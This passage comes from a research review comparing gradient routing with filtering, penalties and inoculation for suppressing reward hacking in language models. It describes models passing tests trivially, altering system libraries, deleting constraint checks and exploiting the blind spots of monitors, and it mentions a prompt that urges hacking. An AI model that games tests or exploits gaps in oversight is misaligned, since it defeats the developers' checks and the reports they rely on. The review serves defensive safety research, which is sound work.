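Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The removable part stayed at one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, so its share of the MLP neurons shrank from 12.5% to about 3%, and proportionally more room for Spanish can't explain the drop in leakage. But the larger models also trained on more data, including more labelled Spanish, and the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. The largest model is less than a hundredth the size of Qwen3-8B.

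Shilov and colleagues marked a quarter of the English stories as certainly English. They used these stories much like anchor updates in routing, but filtering didn't use this information. A developer copying the method needs some examples known to be clean as well as some known to be bad.

Further runs varied the labeller's recall and false-positive rate across the full range. Routing removed more Spanish than filtering at most settings with recall below 100%, with an especially large advantage at recalls of 40% to 80%. Most of the realistic monitors discussed earlier fall in or near that range. Routing's disadvantage in English was largest when the labels were good and shrank as the labels got worse.

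Cloud and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they labelled only a random part of their forest stories, with routing beating filtering as labels became scarce. Roland and colleagues are more cautious about their larger models. They found that filtering worked well as models grew. Their routed modules worked better with partial labels than a LoRA-based alternative, but they say this benefit needs further study.

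### When the missing labels depend on the content

The unlabelled Spanish stories were chosen at random, so the labelled ones were representative of them. Shilov and colleagues also ran a test with more natural labelling errors, in which they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. An automatic classifier gave each article a single topic, so any biology in an article about medicine or chemistry went unlabelled.

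One of their filters dropped exactly the articles that routing treated as biology, which makes this a matched comparison. For each model, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to learn the same amount of biology. This was about 5% of the full training run for the filtered model and about 1% for the routed model. For a model trained with a stricter filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science, it was about 4%. At equal performance on other topics, the routed model knew less biology than either filtered model.

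To check whether the routed model still had the knowledge in some hidden form, Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text until they knew as much biology as the unfiltered model. The routed model needed 350 steps and the model with the matched filter needed 325. Compared with a filtered model that had equally good general knowledge, the routed model recovered its biology faster at first and then at the same pace, so part of the extra removal seems to have been shallow.

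The Wikipedia result is encouraging for routing because the misses weren't random. But biology in a medical article has a lot in common with biology in a biology article, including much of its vocabulary. A hack in a monitor's blind spot may have much less in common with the hacks that the monitor catches.

A perfect filter leaves a model trained from scratch with almost no Spanish, because the model can learn the language only from its training data. Reward hacking differs because a pretrained language model may already tend to cheat, and filtering its later training data can't remove that tendency.

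### Coding episodes with one hack in five labelled

Ward and colleagues tested routing on hacking itself. They trained Qwen3-32B to imitate Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on episodes from the Terminal Wrench dataset. Bercovich and colleagues found that in 2,243 of the dataset's 3,632 hacks, the model submitted a solution that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 428, it replaced or altered system programs or standard libraries.

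Half of the training episodes were hacks and half were honest solutions. Ward and colleagues removed the prompt that had elicited the hacks, so Qwen3-32B saw hacks that seemed to come unprompted. They then labelled a random 20% of the hacks, as if a monitor had perfect precision but only 20% recall. For every 1,000 training episodes, the main methods work as follows:

| Kind of episode | Count | Routing | Monitor filtering | Oracle filtering |
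|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hack | 100 | Updates quarantine adapter only | Dropped | Dropped |
| Unlabelled hack | 400 | Updates both adapters | Kept | Dropped |
| Honest solution | 500 | Updates both adapters | Kept | Kept |

Monitor filtering uses the same labels as routing, and 44% of the episodes it keeps are hacks. Oracle filtering has labels for every hack, which a developer would not have in practice. Routing uses a random 1% of the unlabelled episodes as anchors, including hacks. Ward and colleagues consider hacks among the anchors tolerable here because, unlike in reinforcement learning, they can't add hacks to later batches.

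The baselines also included a control that trained both adapters on all the data and then deleted one, a model trained on all the data with no deletion, and the untrained model. Another baseline used gradient ascent, which reversed the gradient on labelled hacks to push the model away from them. Two more used inoculation prompting, each with a different prompt.

### Inoculation adapters

The baseline closest to routing is the inoculation adapter, described in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). A developer first trains one adapter only on examples of the unwanted behavior. The developer then freezes that adapter, leaves it attached, and trains a second adapter on the real data. The frozen adapter serves the same purpose as an inoculation prompt. The developer then deploys the model with only the second adapter.

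In one of their nine test setups, Riché and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming more likely to give harmful answers in general. The inoculation adapter had been trained on 5,000 ordinary chat exchanges that another model had rewritten to be harmful, most of them probably unrelated to sports. It still reduced harmful answers more than inoculation prompting did, while the model used about as much French. Every example in the sports data contained both French and bad advice, so filtering out the bad advice would have left no training data.

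The method can also keep a model from learning a new ability. In another setup, all the training text was French written in a letter-shifting cipher. When trained with an inoculation adapter that had already learned the cipher, the model learned to speak plain French but didn't reliably learn the cipher.

On average across the nine setups, inoculation adapters gave the best trade-offs between keeping the wanted behavior and suppressing the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better the adapters were than the other methods. The basic version suppressed unwanted behavior strongly but kept less of the wanted behavior than inoculation prompting did. Versions that learned when to turn the frozen adapter down kept more of the wanted behavior than the basic version but suppressed less of the unwanted behavior.

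For their own comparison, Ward and colleagues trained the quarantine adapter on the labelled hacks, froze it, and then trained the retained adapter on the unlabelled episodes. GRAFT differs mainly in that it trains both adapters at the same time.

### Results with a prompt that urges hacking

Ward and colleagues evaluated each model on 99 Terminal Wrench tasks that it had not trained on, all with tests that a model can cheat. GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model, classified each attempt as a hack or not. An attempt counted as correct only if it passed the tests and wasn't classified as a hack.

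They ran the tasks with and without the prompt that Bercovich and colleagues had used to produce the hacks. It tells the model that it is an authorised tester whose job is to pass the checks without doing the work. Testing with such a prompt is useful because training can hide a behavior without removing it. Riché and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, prompts that merely resembled the original could bring the unwanted behavior back. Inoculation adapters left fewer and weaker triggers of this kind.

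With the prompt, the hacking rates were:

| Model | Tasks hacked |
|---|---|
| GRAFT, after deletion | 0% |
| Untrained Qwen3-32B | About 30% |
| Oracle filtering | About 30% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | About 80% |

In the control (last row), imitating the hacks made the model much more willing to cheat on request, and deleting half of the new parameters didn't undo this, so the labels must be responsible for GRAFT's result. GRAFT also solved about as many tasks correctly as oracle filtering did. Ward and colleagues read through GRAFT's episodes and found that every one was an honest attempt.

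Routing with a fifth of the labels could beat filtering with all of them because filtering does not remove a tendency the model already has. Qwen3-32B already hacked 30% of the time when asked, and removing hacks from the data only kept it from learning to hack more. Monitor filtering keeps four fifths of the hacks, so there is little reason to expect a model trained that way to resist the prompt better than one trained with oracle filtering.

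That explains the filter's 30% but not GRAFT's zero. Deleting the quarantine adapter can't remove a tendency that the frozen original model already had. If the retained adapter learned nothing from the hacks, the model should return to roughly its old hacking rate. For the rate to fall to zero, the retained adapter must have learned something that works against hacking.

The earlier toy model suggests how this could happen. Let p be the full model's hacking rate on the training tasks. In imitation training, each hack in the data pushes the log-odds of hacking up in proportion to 1 − p, and each honest episode pushes them down in proportion to p. Labelled hacks count double in the quarantine adapter and not at all in the retained one. For the 1,000 episodes above:

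push on retained adapter = 400(1 − p) − 500p = 400 − 900p

push on quarantine adapter = 600(1 − p) − 500p = 600 − 1,100p

The two pushes sum to zero when p is 0.5, so the full model settles at hacking half the time, like its training data. But at that point the retained adapter still gets a push of −50 and the quarantine adapter +50. The quarantine adapter keeps moving towards hacking, and the retained adapter keeps moving away from it, offsetting the change. When the developer deletes the quarantine adapter, the retained adapter's shift away from hacking remains. The anchor episodes counteract this shift, since 44% of them are hacks, but there are only about nine, so they can add at most about +4.

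Oracle filtering leaves only the 500 honest episodes, so the push away from hacking is −500p. Without the prompt, the untrained model hacks on fewer than about 5% of tasks. If its rate on the training tasks is similar, the push starts at −25 or weaker and fades as p falls. The model therefore gets little training against hacking, which it rarely does unless asked.

An inoculation adapter falls in between. The inoculation adapter is frozen, so the retained adapter stops changing once the full model hacks in 44% of episodes, the same share as in the unlabelled data. This is consistent with GRAFT doing better than the inoculation adapter in this experiment. But the calculation assumes that all hacks are alike and that the compensation carries over to a prompt that never appeared in training. Nobody has tested either assumption here.

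The model hacked in none of the 99 tasks, but it may still hack occasionally. If its true rate were 3%, it would have about a 5% chance of completing all 99 without a hack. It also attempted each task only once with this prompt. The gap between 0% and 30% is too large to be an accident of which tasks Ward and colleagues tested, but they trained only one model per method, so we don't know how much the result would vary between training runs.

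It is also unclear whether a developer should want this result. The prompt says the tester is authorised, and looking for holes in a test suite is legitimate work, so a model that solves the task honestly instead is ignoring its instructions. Ward and colleagues make this point and present the result only as evidence that routing can reduce a tendency. A developer who needs help finding exploits could keep a copy of the model with the quarantine adapter attached.

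### Results without the prompt

The runs without the prompt are closer to ordinary use, and they support routing less strongly. GRAFT's hacking rate was among the lowest, but nearly every method stayed below about 5%, as did the untrained model. The two exceptions were monitor filtering and the model trained on everything with no deletion. Routing therefore did better than filtering with the same labels, which is the comparison a developer most needs.

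But the control that ignored the labels and then deleted one adapter also stayed below about 5%, and it solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did. In these runs, most of GRAFT's advantage over filtering could come from deleting parameters, regardless of how the labels had affected them. A fairer filtering baseline would train two adapters on the filtered data and delete one.

The samples are also small. Ward and colleagues gave GRAFT and most of the other methods four attempts at each task, but gave monitor filtering only one. If a method hacked on 5 of 99 single attempts, the 90% interval for its hack rate would run from about 2.5% to 10%, so this test can't rank methods that all hack rarely.

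A low rate without the prompt can also hide a model's ability to find exploits. *Investigating reward hacking*, a blog post from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes fine-tuning the same model, Qwen3-32B, on examples of exploits and then testing it on 13 new kinds. The model found about 35% of them when told to look, but exploited fewer than 5% when not told. GPT-OSS-20B also found about 35% when told to look, but it cheated in about a quarter of cases when not told. Qwen3-32B may be slow to start cheating on its own, which would make every method look good without the prompt.

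### What random labels make easy

The random labelling in this experiment favored routing. By a rough count, the training set contained 1,500 hacks, of which 300 had labels. Faked timers, counters or scores make up 6.5% of the hacks in Terminal Wrench, so a random 300 would include about 20 examples. It would also include about seven examples of weakening security while reporting compliance, which makes up 2.2%. The quarantine adapter could therefore train on labelled examples of nearly every kind of hack it was supposed to remove. If a monitor consistently missed one kind, the adapter would have few or no labelled examples of it.

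The hacks all came from models following the red-team prompt, while the honest episodes came from models that were never given it, so the two sets may also have differed in ways unrelated to cheating. Ward and colleagues removed the prompt from the training data, but the models' comments may still have reflected it, for example by describing the work as a search for weaknesses. The quarantine adapter could have learned to recognise that style, which labelled and unlabelled hacks would share. In a real training run, all the episodes come from the same model under the same instructions, so a missed hack might look much more like honest work.

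## Reinforcement learning tests with a blind spot in the monitor

In reinforcement learning, the number of missed hacks the model sees can grow during training, whereas with a fixed dataset it is set in advance. Two experiments have compared routing with some form of filtering in this setting. Both used very small models, and the earlier one used an unusual kind of filter.

### A gridworld with partial oversight

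In the earlier experiment, a gridworld, Cloud and colleagues wanted an agent to walk to a diamond and not to a ghost. The agent, the diamond and the ghost start on random squares, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either object or has made 32 moves. In each episode, the diamond's square and the ghost's square each have a separate chance of being under oversight. The researchers set this probability, called the oversight level. If the agent reaches an object on a square without oversight, the trainer learns that it reached an object but not which one.

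The policy observes which squares are under oversight, so it can go to the ghost exactly when the trainer won't detect it. No reward function can prevent this, because the trainer has to give the ghost and the diamond the same reward at squares without oversight.

Cloud and colleagues compared routing with two main alternatives. One was a penalty, which gave the agent −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching anything else. The other was a filter that dropped every episode in which the agent reached something the trainer couldn't identify, but kept episodes with visible ghosts and gave them a reward of −1. The experiment didn't include an ordinary filter, which would drop the episodes with visible ghosts and keep the unidentified ones with full reward. Such a filter would probably have had the same weakness as the penalty, because it would still reward the agent for reaching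 unseen ghosts.

Training ran for 20,000 steps, or 328 million moves. The researchers then scored each policy on 512 new grids by its true return, which gives +1 for a diamond and −1 for a ghost, and favors short paths.

Routing beat both penalizing and filtering at low oversight, even when only 1% of squares were supervised. At 5%, it did about as well as the others did with six times as much oversight. The penalized policy learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to walk to nearby ghosts otherwise. The filtered policy never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond when oversight was below 40%, however long it trained.

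The filter fails mainly because it keeps too few episodes in which the agent reaches something; missed ghosts matter little. It always keeps an episode in which the agent reaches nothing, because the outcome is known. At 10% oversight, it keeps only about a tenth of the other episodes. If an untrained policy reaches a square half of the time, about 91% of the episodes the filter keeps are failures. An ordinary filter would have this problem only if its monitor flagged a large share of honest successes, so the gridworld is weak evidence on whether routing beats the kind of filtering that a developer would use.

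An additional baseline, an "oracle" filter, gives a clearer measure of how useful the labels were. It had access to every outcome but trained on a random share of episodes equal to the oversight level. At 10% oversight, it needed three to four times as many steps as routing to reach the same performance, but its final return was about 0.2 higher. The routed policy almost never went out of its way to reach a ghost, but it would walk into one on the shortest path to the diamond. Removing the ghost module had removed the policy's tendency to seek ghosts without teaching it to avoid them.

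The policy relied on its gate as well as on gradient routing. When Cloud and colleagues fixed the gate to always mix the diamond and ghost modules equally, the modules specialized early in training, but on average the specialization then faded. Using the gate without routing didn't reliably produce specialization either. GRAFT has no such gate, so we can't assume the gridworld result applies to it.

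### Stopping the penalized run early

Other researchers later reproduced the gridworld experiment with eight runs per method and argued that the original results understated how well the penalty could work. At 1% oversight, the penalized policy's true return rose at first, then fell as the policy learned to exploit unsupervised squares. They held some supervised episodes out of training and kept the version of the policy that scored best on them. With this early stopping, the penalty mostly matched routing, but it was still slightly worse at 1% oversight because the penalized policy's best version was not as good as the routed policy's.

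Early stopping is an easy remedy, and a fair comparison should include it, but it uses up labels. With 1% oversight, for example, the researchers could train on half of the supervised episodes and validate on the other half. They also chose the stopping settings for the 1% comparison by hand, after seeing where performance peaked.

Early stopping is harder when the monitor has a blind spot, because it works only if the held-out score falls when the policy starts to cheat. A monitor that never flags hard-coded answers won't flag them in held-out episodes either, so the score will keep rising. The developer would need another way to detect the hack on at least a few episodes, such as a hidden test suite.

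The reply also covers only the penalty. Nobody has tried early stopping with an ordinary filter in the gridworld, even though filtering only slows the learning of many missed hacks, which should leave more time to stop.

### Six toy tasks with a filtering arm

The six toy tasks come closer to the comparison a developer needs. Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M on each task with three random seeds, for 500 to 2,000 steps. Hacking earns no reward on half of the prompts, which the model can learn to recognize. In the addition task, for instance, the grader rewards the hack only when the sum is above 1,000, and in a task about cities, only when the city is in the Americas.

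Each monitor catches every hack of one kind and none of another:

| Task | What the grader wrongly rewards | What the monitor misses | Share of hacks flagged before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| `repeat_extra` | Repeating a phrase more than once | Repeats with other words in between | About 33% |
| `addition` | Adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Answers that use the other three words but not "indeed" | 81% |
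| `sort` | Copying the list without sorting it | Copies with commas or other text between the numbers | 30% |
| `object_qa` | The same four words | Answers in which "indeed" is the only one of the four | 20% |
| `cities_qa` | The same four words | Answers that use the other three words but not "indeed" | 59% |
| `persona_qa` | Flattering words, such as "lovely" | Flattery without the word "beautiful" | 33% |

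The last column shows the monitor's recall over all hacks at the start of training, calculated from the untrained model's hacking rates. Recall varies a good deal between tasks, and in four of the six the monitor initially missed most hacks.

The reward available in the blind spot also varies. In `addition`, each of the four words earns 0.1 points, up to 0.3, so a model can collect the full bonus unflagged by using "actually", "exactly" and "quite". In `object_qa` it can collect only 0.1 points unflagged, but that was still enough for the penalized model to end up using "indeed" consistently.

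Ward and colleagues compared ordinary training, a penalty, filtering, GRAFT, GRAFT without the anchor updates, and a control that trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one. All six used the same adapters and nearly the same settings. For each task, Ward and colleagues chose a penalty of 2, 5 or 10 points, using only quantities that a developer could observe.

Filtering and the penalty both nearly eliminated detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones.

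The deployed GRAFT model hacked less than the filtered and penalized models in all six tasks. Its average rates of detectable and undetectable hacking across the tasks were so close to the untrained model's that the points overlap on the researchers' plot. Undetectable hacks made up between 0.2% and 6.4% of the untrained model's answers, depending on the task. The deployed model also improved at the tasks, though often by less than the penalized model did.

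This is the best evidence so far for preferring routing to filtering in reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same monitor, and the researchers counted the hacks it couldn't detect. Preempted exploration also can't explain the whole difference between the methods.

### Other explanations for the toy results

Deletion by itself is unlikely to explain the gap between GRAFT and filtering, even though GRAFT deletes half of the trained parameters and filtering deletes none. The control also had one adapter deleted after training, but it still used both the detectable and the undetectable hacks it had learned. Filtering followed by deletion might do somewhat better than filtering alone, but the control gives little reason to expect it to match GRAFT.

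The penalty in the anchor updates complicates the result more, because it means the GRAFT arm didn't test routing alone. The penalty could help explain why the deployed model rarely used detectable hacks, but it can't easily explain the low rate of undetectable ones, because penalizing only the hacks that the monitor detects pushes the model towards those it misses.

Average hacking was also close to the untrained model's level when there were no anchor updates, and so no penalty. This supports the same reading, but some of those models did so badly at their tasks that their low hacking rates mean little.

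In the other variation, Ward and colleagues used the prompts on which hacking earns nothing as the anchors. The deployed model didn't hack at all, even with 16 target episodes for every anchor episode. With a penalty instead, hacking persisted in five of the tasks even when half of the training episodes came from the same anchors. One clean episode in 17 seems unlikely to have stopped the retained adapter from learning undetectable hacks in the other 16, though training on the clean prompts could have produced much of the improvement at the target tasks. Ward and colleagues didn't test filtering in this variation.

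The choice of tasks matters more, because Ward and colleagues adjusted the hacks and monitors until ordinary training led to a high rate of the detectable hack and a penalty failed to suppress the undetectable one. They did not adjust the blind spots to make GRAFT look good, but the first condition still suits routing because it gives the quarantine adapter plenty of flagged hacks to learn from. The second condition guarantees a poor result for the penalty and makes one likely for a filter with the same blind spot. The experiment therefore shows that routing can succeed where filtering fails, but not how often a developer would meet such a case.

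The detectable and undetectable hacks were also very similar. A quarantine adapter that learns to add an emphatic word has learned most of what it needs to say either "actually" or "indeed", and an unsorted list with commas is nearly the same answer as one without them. Absorption and inoculation should therefore both be unusually easy here. Other pairs of hacks, such as overwriting a test function and hard-coding its expected outputs, have much less in common.

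### When the monitor also misses detectable hacks

In a further experiment, Ward and colleagues kept the blind spots and also varied the probability that the monitors flagged a detectable hack, setting it to 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. At 0.1, the monitor would have flagged about 2% of all the hacks that the untrained model produced in `object_qa`, and about 8% in `addition`.

GRAFT resulted in less hacking than a penalty did at every setting, again over three seeds. In many of the tasks, it still reduced hacking considerably when the monitor flagged only one in ten detectable hacks, though the deployed model was often worse at the task than the model trained with a penalty.

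The reduction at 10% recall is larger than simple sharing between the adapters would suggest. Suppose every missed hack updates both adapters equally. Out of ten detectable hacks, the flagged one adds two units to the quarantine adapter, and each of the nine missed ones adds one unit to each adapter. The quarantine adapter then holds 11 of the 20 units, or 55%. In the earlier two-strategy model, where the full model's hacking rate rises from 2% to 98%, deleting that adapter would leave a hacking rate of about 40%. If the deployed models' hacking rates were well below that, something else must have protected them. Absorption and the penalized anchors are both candidates, but the sweep doesn't separate their effects.

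The penalty in the sweep was rather weak. It stayed at 2 points for every task, so at 10% recall it averaged only 0.2 points per detectable hack, less than the 0.3 that three emphatic words earn. The 5-point penalty from the main comparison would have averaged 0.5 points, enough to outweigh that reward. In `persona_qa`, where flattery earns up to 0.9 points, a developer would need a 10-point penalty. A larger penalty would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it, because it would not have affected the undetectable hacks.

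The sweep had no filtering arm, even though the difference between routing and filtering should be greatest when the monitor is weak. In the earlier toy model of filtering, a rare hack still grows at 90% of its unfiltered rate when the monitor has 10% recall and misses at random, so a filter that weak would hardly change the outcome of a long training run.

### Swapping the words that the monitor detects

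Routing failed most clearly after a small change to the `addition` task. Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable words, so that the monitor flagged "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but missed "indeed". The deployed model then hacked about 60% of the time.

Before training, "indeed" was by far the more common hack. The model hacked in 14.7% of its answers, using "indeed" in 11.9% and only other hacks in the remaining 2.8%. The original monitor therefore caught about 81% of these hacks, while the swapped one may have caught as little as 19%.

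But low recall at the start can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT worked in `object_qa`, where the monitor follows the same rule as the swapped one and began with a recall of 20%. The two-hack model from the discussion of preempted exploration, with plain answers in place of failures, roughly estimates what would happen without absorption. It predicts that the deployed model would use the unflagged hack in about 62% of answers in `object_qa` and 69% in the swapped `addition` task. Routing did far better than that in `object_qa` but only a little better in the swapped `addition` task.

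A more likely explanation is the mix of hacks later in training. In `object_qa`, ordinary training leads to frequent use of both "indeed" and "actually", so the monitor can flag many examples. Ward and colleagues had set up `addition` so that ordinary training would favor the hack that the original monitor could detect. After they swapped the words, training favored the hack that the new monitor missed, and the quarantine adapter probably received few flagged examples. They made the same swap in `cities_qa` and `persona_qa`, where GRAFT mostly kept working, and they attribute this to the substantial share of hacks that remained detectable.

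Routing seems to need a monitor that catches a good part of the hacking that emerges during training. A developer can't be sure of meeting this condition, because they can't know in advance which hack will dominate. An audit partway through the run could show whether the monitor is missing it.

The researchers don't report a filtered run with the swapped monitor, so the result shows that routing can fail but not that filtering would have been the better choice. A filter would also have left "indeed" in training with full reward, and could well have done as badly or worse.

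### Countdown with Qwen3-8B

The Countdown experiment used a much larger model and hacks that differ more from one another. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps, with eight seeds for GRAFT and three for each baseline. The monitor flagged only trivially passing tests. It missed two other main hacks, deleting the rule that each number may appear only once and replacing the numbers with an easier problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model deleted the rule in 1.6% of episodes and replaced the numbers in 0.8%.

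The tests did not compare routing with filtering. The baselines were ordinary training, a penalty, inoculation prompting, training on the LeetCode anchor task alone, a control without routing that deleted one adapter, and preventative steering. Preventative steering adds a fixed direction associated with hacking to the model's internal activations during training and removes it afterwards. It works on much the same principle as inoculation prompting.

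| Model | Hacking |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7%, including 2.0% trivial tests |
| Penalty | No trivial tests, but about 26% constraint removal |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |

The penalized model removed the constraint check at similar rates whatever the size of the penalty. Ward and colleagues also found that a developer choosing among the baselines by reward and the monitor's flags would have deployed the penalized model, even though it hacked in 28% of episodes.

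The cleanest comparison is between GRAFT and the unrouted control. Both used the same learning rate and deletion step, so the difference between 1.6% and 22% must come from how GRAFT used the flags. The comparison with the penalty is less clean because the penalized model trained with a learning rate three times as high. The researchers reasonably tuned the rate separately for the two methods, so the runs differ in more than their use of the flags.

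The full model never learned the undetectable hacks, so the experiment's 1.6% is fairly convincing evidence of preempted exploration, but it doesn't show that hacks the monitor can't see were removed.

A filtered run would have been informative, because the penalized model's 26% is a poor estimate of how a filtered model would behave. A filtered model might well have discovered constraint removal too, but perhaps more slowly.

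### When only half of the prompts allow hacking

In the main Countdown experiment, the model can hack on every prompt. Ward and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the prompts describing the test file as read-only. On those prompts, the grader ignores any changes to the tests or the numbers, so the model has to do the arithmetic.

All the methods then solved about the same share of problems when hacking was impossible, and inoculation prompting avoided hacks as well as GRAFT did. Inoculation prompting is a serious rival because it needs no second adapter and no monitor during training. The researchers did use the monitor beforehand to find candidate prompts, and they reported the strongest of several they tried. In one prompt, they told the model to rewrite the checking function so that it always returns True, and in another they told it only to make the test pass by any means.

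Many real training runs probably resemble this version more than the original, since they mix tasks a model can cheat on with tasks it can't. This version also had no filtering arm, so we don't know whether filtering would have caught up too.

### Testing the trained models on other tasks

On HumanEval and the hackable version of LeetCode, deleting the quarantine adapter brought hacking down to roughly the level before reinforcement learning. The baselines give some perspective on those numbers:

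| Model after Countdown training | Hacking on HumanEval | Hacking on hackable LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29% | 63% |
| Penalty | 7% | 39% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | 3% | 25% |
| LeetCode anchors only | 1% | 9% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1% | 10% |

Nearly all of the penalized model's hacks on LeetCode were of kinds that the Countdown monitor would not have flagged.

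The LeetCode column makes GRAFT look somewhat better than it should, because GRAFT's retained adapter was trained on LeetCode problems during the anchor updates, in a version that didn't allow hacking, while the penalized model was not. Training on those anchors alone gave almost the same hacking rate. HumanEval is the fairer test, but the penalized model's 7% average there comes from only three runs.

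### The experiments side by side

The table lists these experiments alongside the Terminal Wrench experiment, which used supervised training and random labels. Only the toy-task and Terminal Wrench experiments compare routing with an ordinary filter that used the same flags.

| Experiment | Monitor's errors | Filtering arm | Undetected hacking left by each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Random, but visible to the policy | Yes, but it drops unidentified outcomes instead of flagged ones | Penalty: walks to nearby unsupervised ghosts. Filtering: fails to learn the task below 40% oversight. Routing: reaches ghosts mainly when they are in the way |
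| Six toy tasks | Blind spot | Yes | Filtering and penalty: high. GRAFT: about the untrained model's level on average |
| Toy tasks with lower recall | Blind spot plus random misses | No | GRAFT: less hacking overall than the penalty at every recall |
| `addition` with the words swapped | Blind spot covering the more common hack | No | GRAFT: about 60%, counting all hacks |
| Countdown | Blind spot | No | Penalty: about 26% constraint removal. GRAFT: at most 1.6% |
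| Countdown, half of prompts hackable | Blind spot | No | Inoculation prompting: about the same overall hacking rate as GRAFT |
| Terminal Wrench (supervised) | Random, with 80% of hacks unlabelled | Yes | Counting all hacks, without the prompt that urges hacking: GRAFT below about 5%, filtering with the same labels higher. With the prompt: GRAFT 0%, oracle filtering about 30% |

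## What each method costs in honest performance

Filtering and routing both give up some of the improvement that training is meant to produce. Filtering discards honest work that the monitor flags by mistake. Routing uses that work to train parameters that the developer later deletes, and those parameters also learn from honest work that the monitor did not flag.

### Thirty honest episodes flagged by mistake

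In the earlier batch of 1,000 episodes, the monitor wrongly flagged 18 of the 350 honest solutions and 12 of the 250 honest failures. A filter drops all 30, so the model loses 5% of its honest training data. A penalty does more damage, because it teaches the model to avoid the 18 correct solutions.

Under routing, the retained adapter also learns nothing from the 30 episodes. Routing would lose some of the learning from honest solutions even if the monitor made no mistakes, because the other 332 solutions update both the retained adapter and the quarantine adapter, which is later deleted. If they update both equally, the retained adapter gets 332 units of learning and the quarantine adapter gets 368, of which only 36 come from the 18 flagged solutions (counted double). Deletion then removes just over half of what the full model learned from honest solutions.

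The two-strategy model gives a rough idea of what this does to the deployed model. Suppose that hacking is impossible on some type of problem, and that training continues until the model solves 90% of these problems instead of 35%. If the monitor flags a share f of all honest episodes, the retained adapter gets (1 − f)/2 of the rise in log-odds. A filtered model keeps the whole rise, but its log-odds grow at only 1 − f times the usual rate. Without anchor updates, this gives:

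| False-positive rate | Extra training steps with a filter | Filtered model solves | Routed model solves after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 90% | 69% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 67% |
| 40% | 67% | 90% | 56% |

In this model, false positives lengthen training with a filter, whereas with routing they reduce skill. If the trainer averages over only the kept episodes, the filter needs no extra steps, but its updates are noisier. At a 5% false-positive rate, nearly all of the skill lost with routing is due to sharing between the adapters. Anchor updates can recover some of that skill because they train only the retained adapter.

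False positives hurt a filter most on hard problems. If a group contains one honest solution and the rest are failures, flagging the solution leaves all the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. With routing, the retained adapter also learns nothing from it, but the quarantine adapter makes the full model more likely to solve the problem again, and the monitor probably won't flag the next solution.

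### When the monitor always flags one honest method

False positives can follow a pattern, just as misses can. A judge might flag every solution that prints its own test cases, including correct ones. With filtering, the model gets no reward for these solutions, but it can still learn to solve the problems another way. With routing, the model can learn the flagged method in the quarantine adapter, which leaves it little reason to learn another.

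The earlier example with two hacks also applies here, because the arithmetic is the same whether or not the rewarded behavior is honest. Suppose the model starts out using one honest method in 1.8% of episodes and another in 0.2%, and the monitor always flags the first and never flags the second. After 78 steps, the filtered model uses the unflagged method in about 82% of episodes, while the routed model uses it in about 9% after deletion. Preempted exploration, which protected the deployed model from an undetected hack in the earlier example, here prevents it from learning an honest skill.

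Absorption and inoculation could also reduce how much honest skill the retained adapter learns. If the quarantine adapter has learned something useful for the task, honest episodes may strengthen that skill there and change the retained adapter less.

### What experiments show about false positives

The routing experiments on reward hacking don't test how false positives affect honest performance. Ward and colleagues varied how many hacks the monitor missed but not how many honest episodes it flagged. Their Countdown monitor and Terminal Wrench labels flagged only genuine hacks. Wong and colleagues, whose study appeared in November 2026, did vary the false-positive rate but didn't test routing. No published reinforcement learning experiment seems to vary false positives under routing.

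They recommend setting the monitor's threshold for high recall, even if that produces many false positives. Their medical chat result suggests that filtering can sometimes preserve performance under such a threshold, since performance barely fell even though the probe flagged nearly half of the honest episodes. But the easier questions in that run may have made up for some of the lost data. The same advice may not apply to routing.

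Filtering reduces honest performance very little when hacks are rare and the labels are correct. Khalifa and colleagues removed every hacked example from the data that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imitated before reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout training, and the true reward rose to about 0.78.

The main evidence on routing with false positives comes from Shilov and colleagues' fixed-data experiments. In these experiments, routing's disadvantage in English shrank as the labels got worse, probably in part because the filter discarded more English data. Every routed run also had a clean set containing 10% of the English stories, whatever the labeller's false-positive rate.

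Their Wikipedia experiment shows how much nearby knowledge each method can cost. For each model, they estimated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well:

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Routing biology articles | 5% less | 38% less |
| Filtering out biology articles | 10% more | 7% less |
| Filtering out biology and the three related subjects | 15% more | 67% less |

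Elsewhere in the paper, routing reduces general knowledge by 6%. The filters improved general knowledge because every model trained for the same number of steps, and the models trained on filtered data spent more of those steps on other topics. With the same labels, routing removed far more knowledge of the related subjects than filtering did. The stricter filter removed even more, because it dropped whole articles on those subjects. Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that knows less biology will predict medical text less accurately.

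Letting biology articles update more of the retained parameters could reduce this performance loss, but the versions that did so gave a worse trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping everything else.

### How much skill deletion removes

In the toy tasks, GRAFT often ended up worse at the intended task than the reward penalty did. Ward and colleagues suggest that the quarantine adapter may have learned useful skills from unflagged episodes, or that the full model may have hacked so often that it produced few honest solutions to learn from.

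Routing seems to reduce honest performance less on Countdown, where the deployed model solved about as many problems as the best baselines. The control that ignored the flags and then deleted one adapter did equally well, so using the flags did not visibly reduce performance beyond any effect of deletion. Training on the LeetCode anchors alone improved Countdown performance only slightly, so most of GRAFT's improvement must have come from the Countdown episodes.

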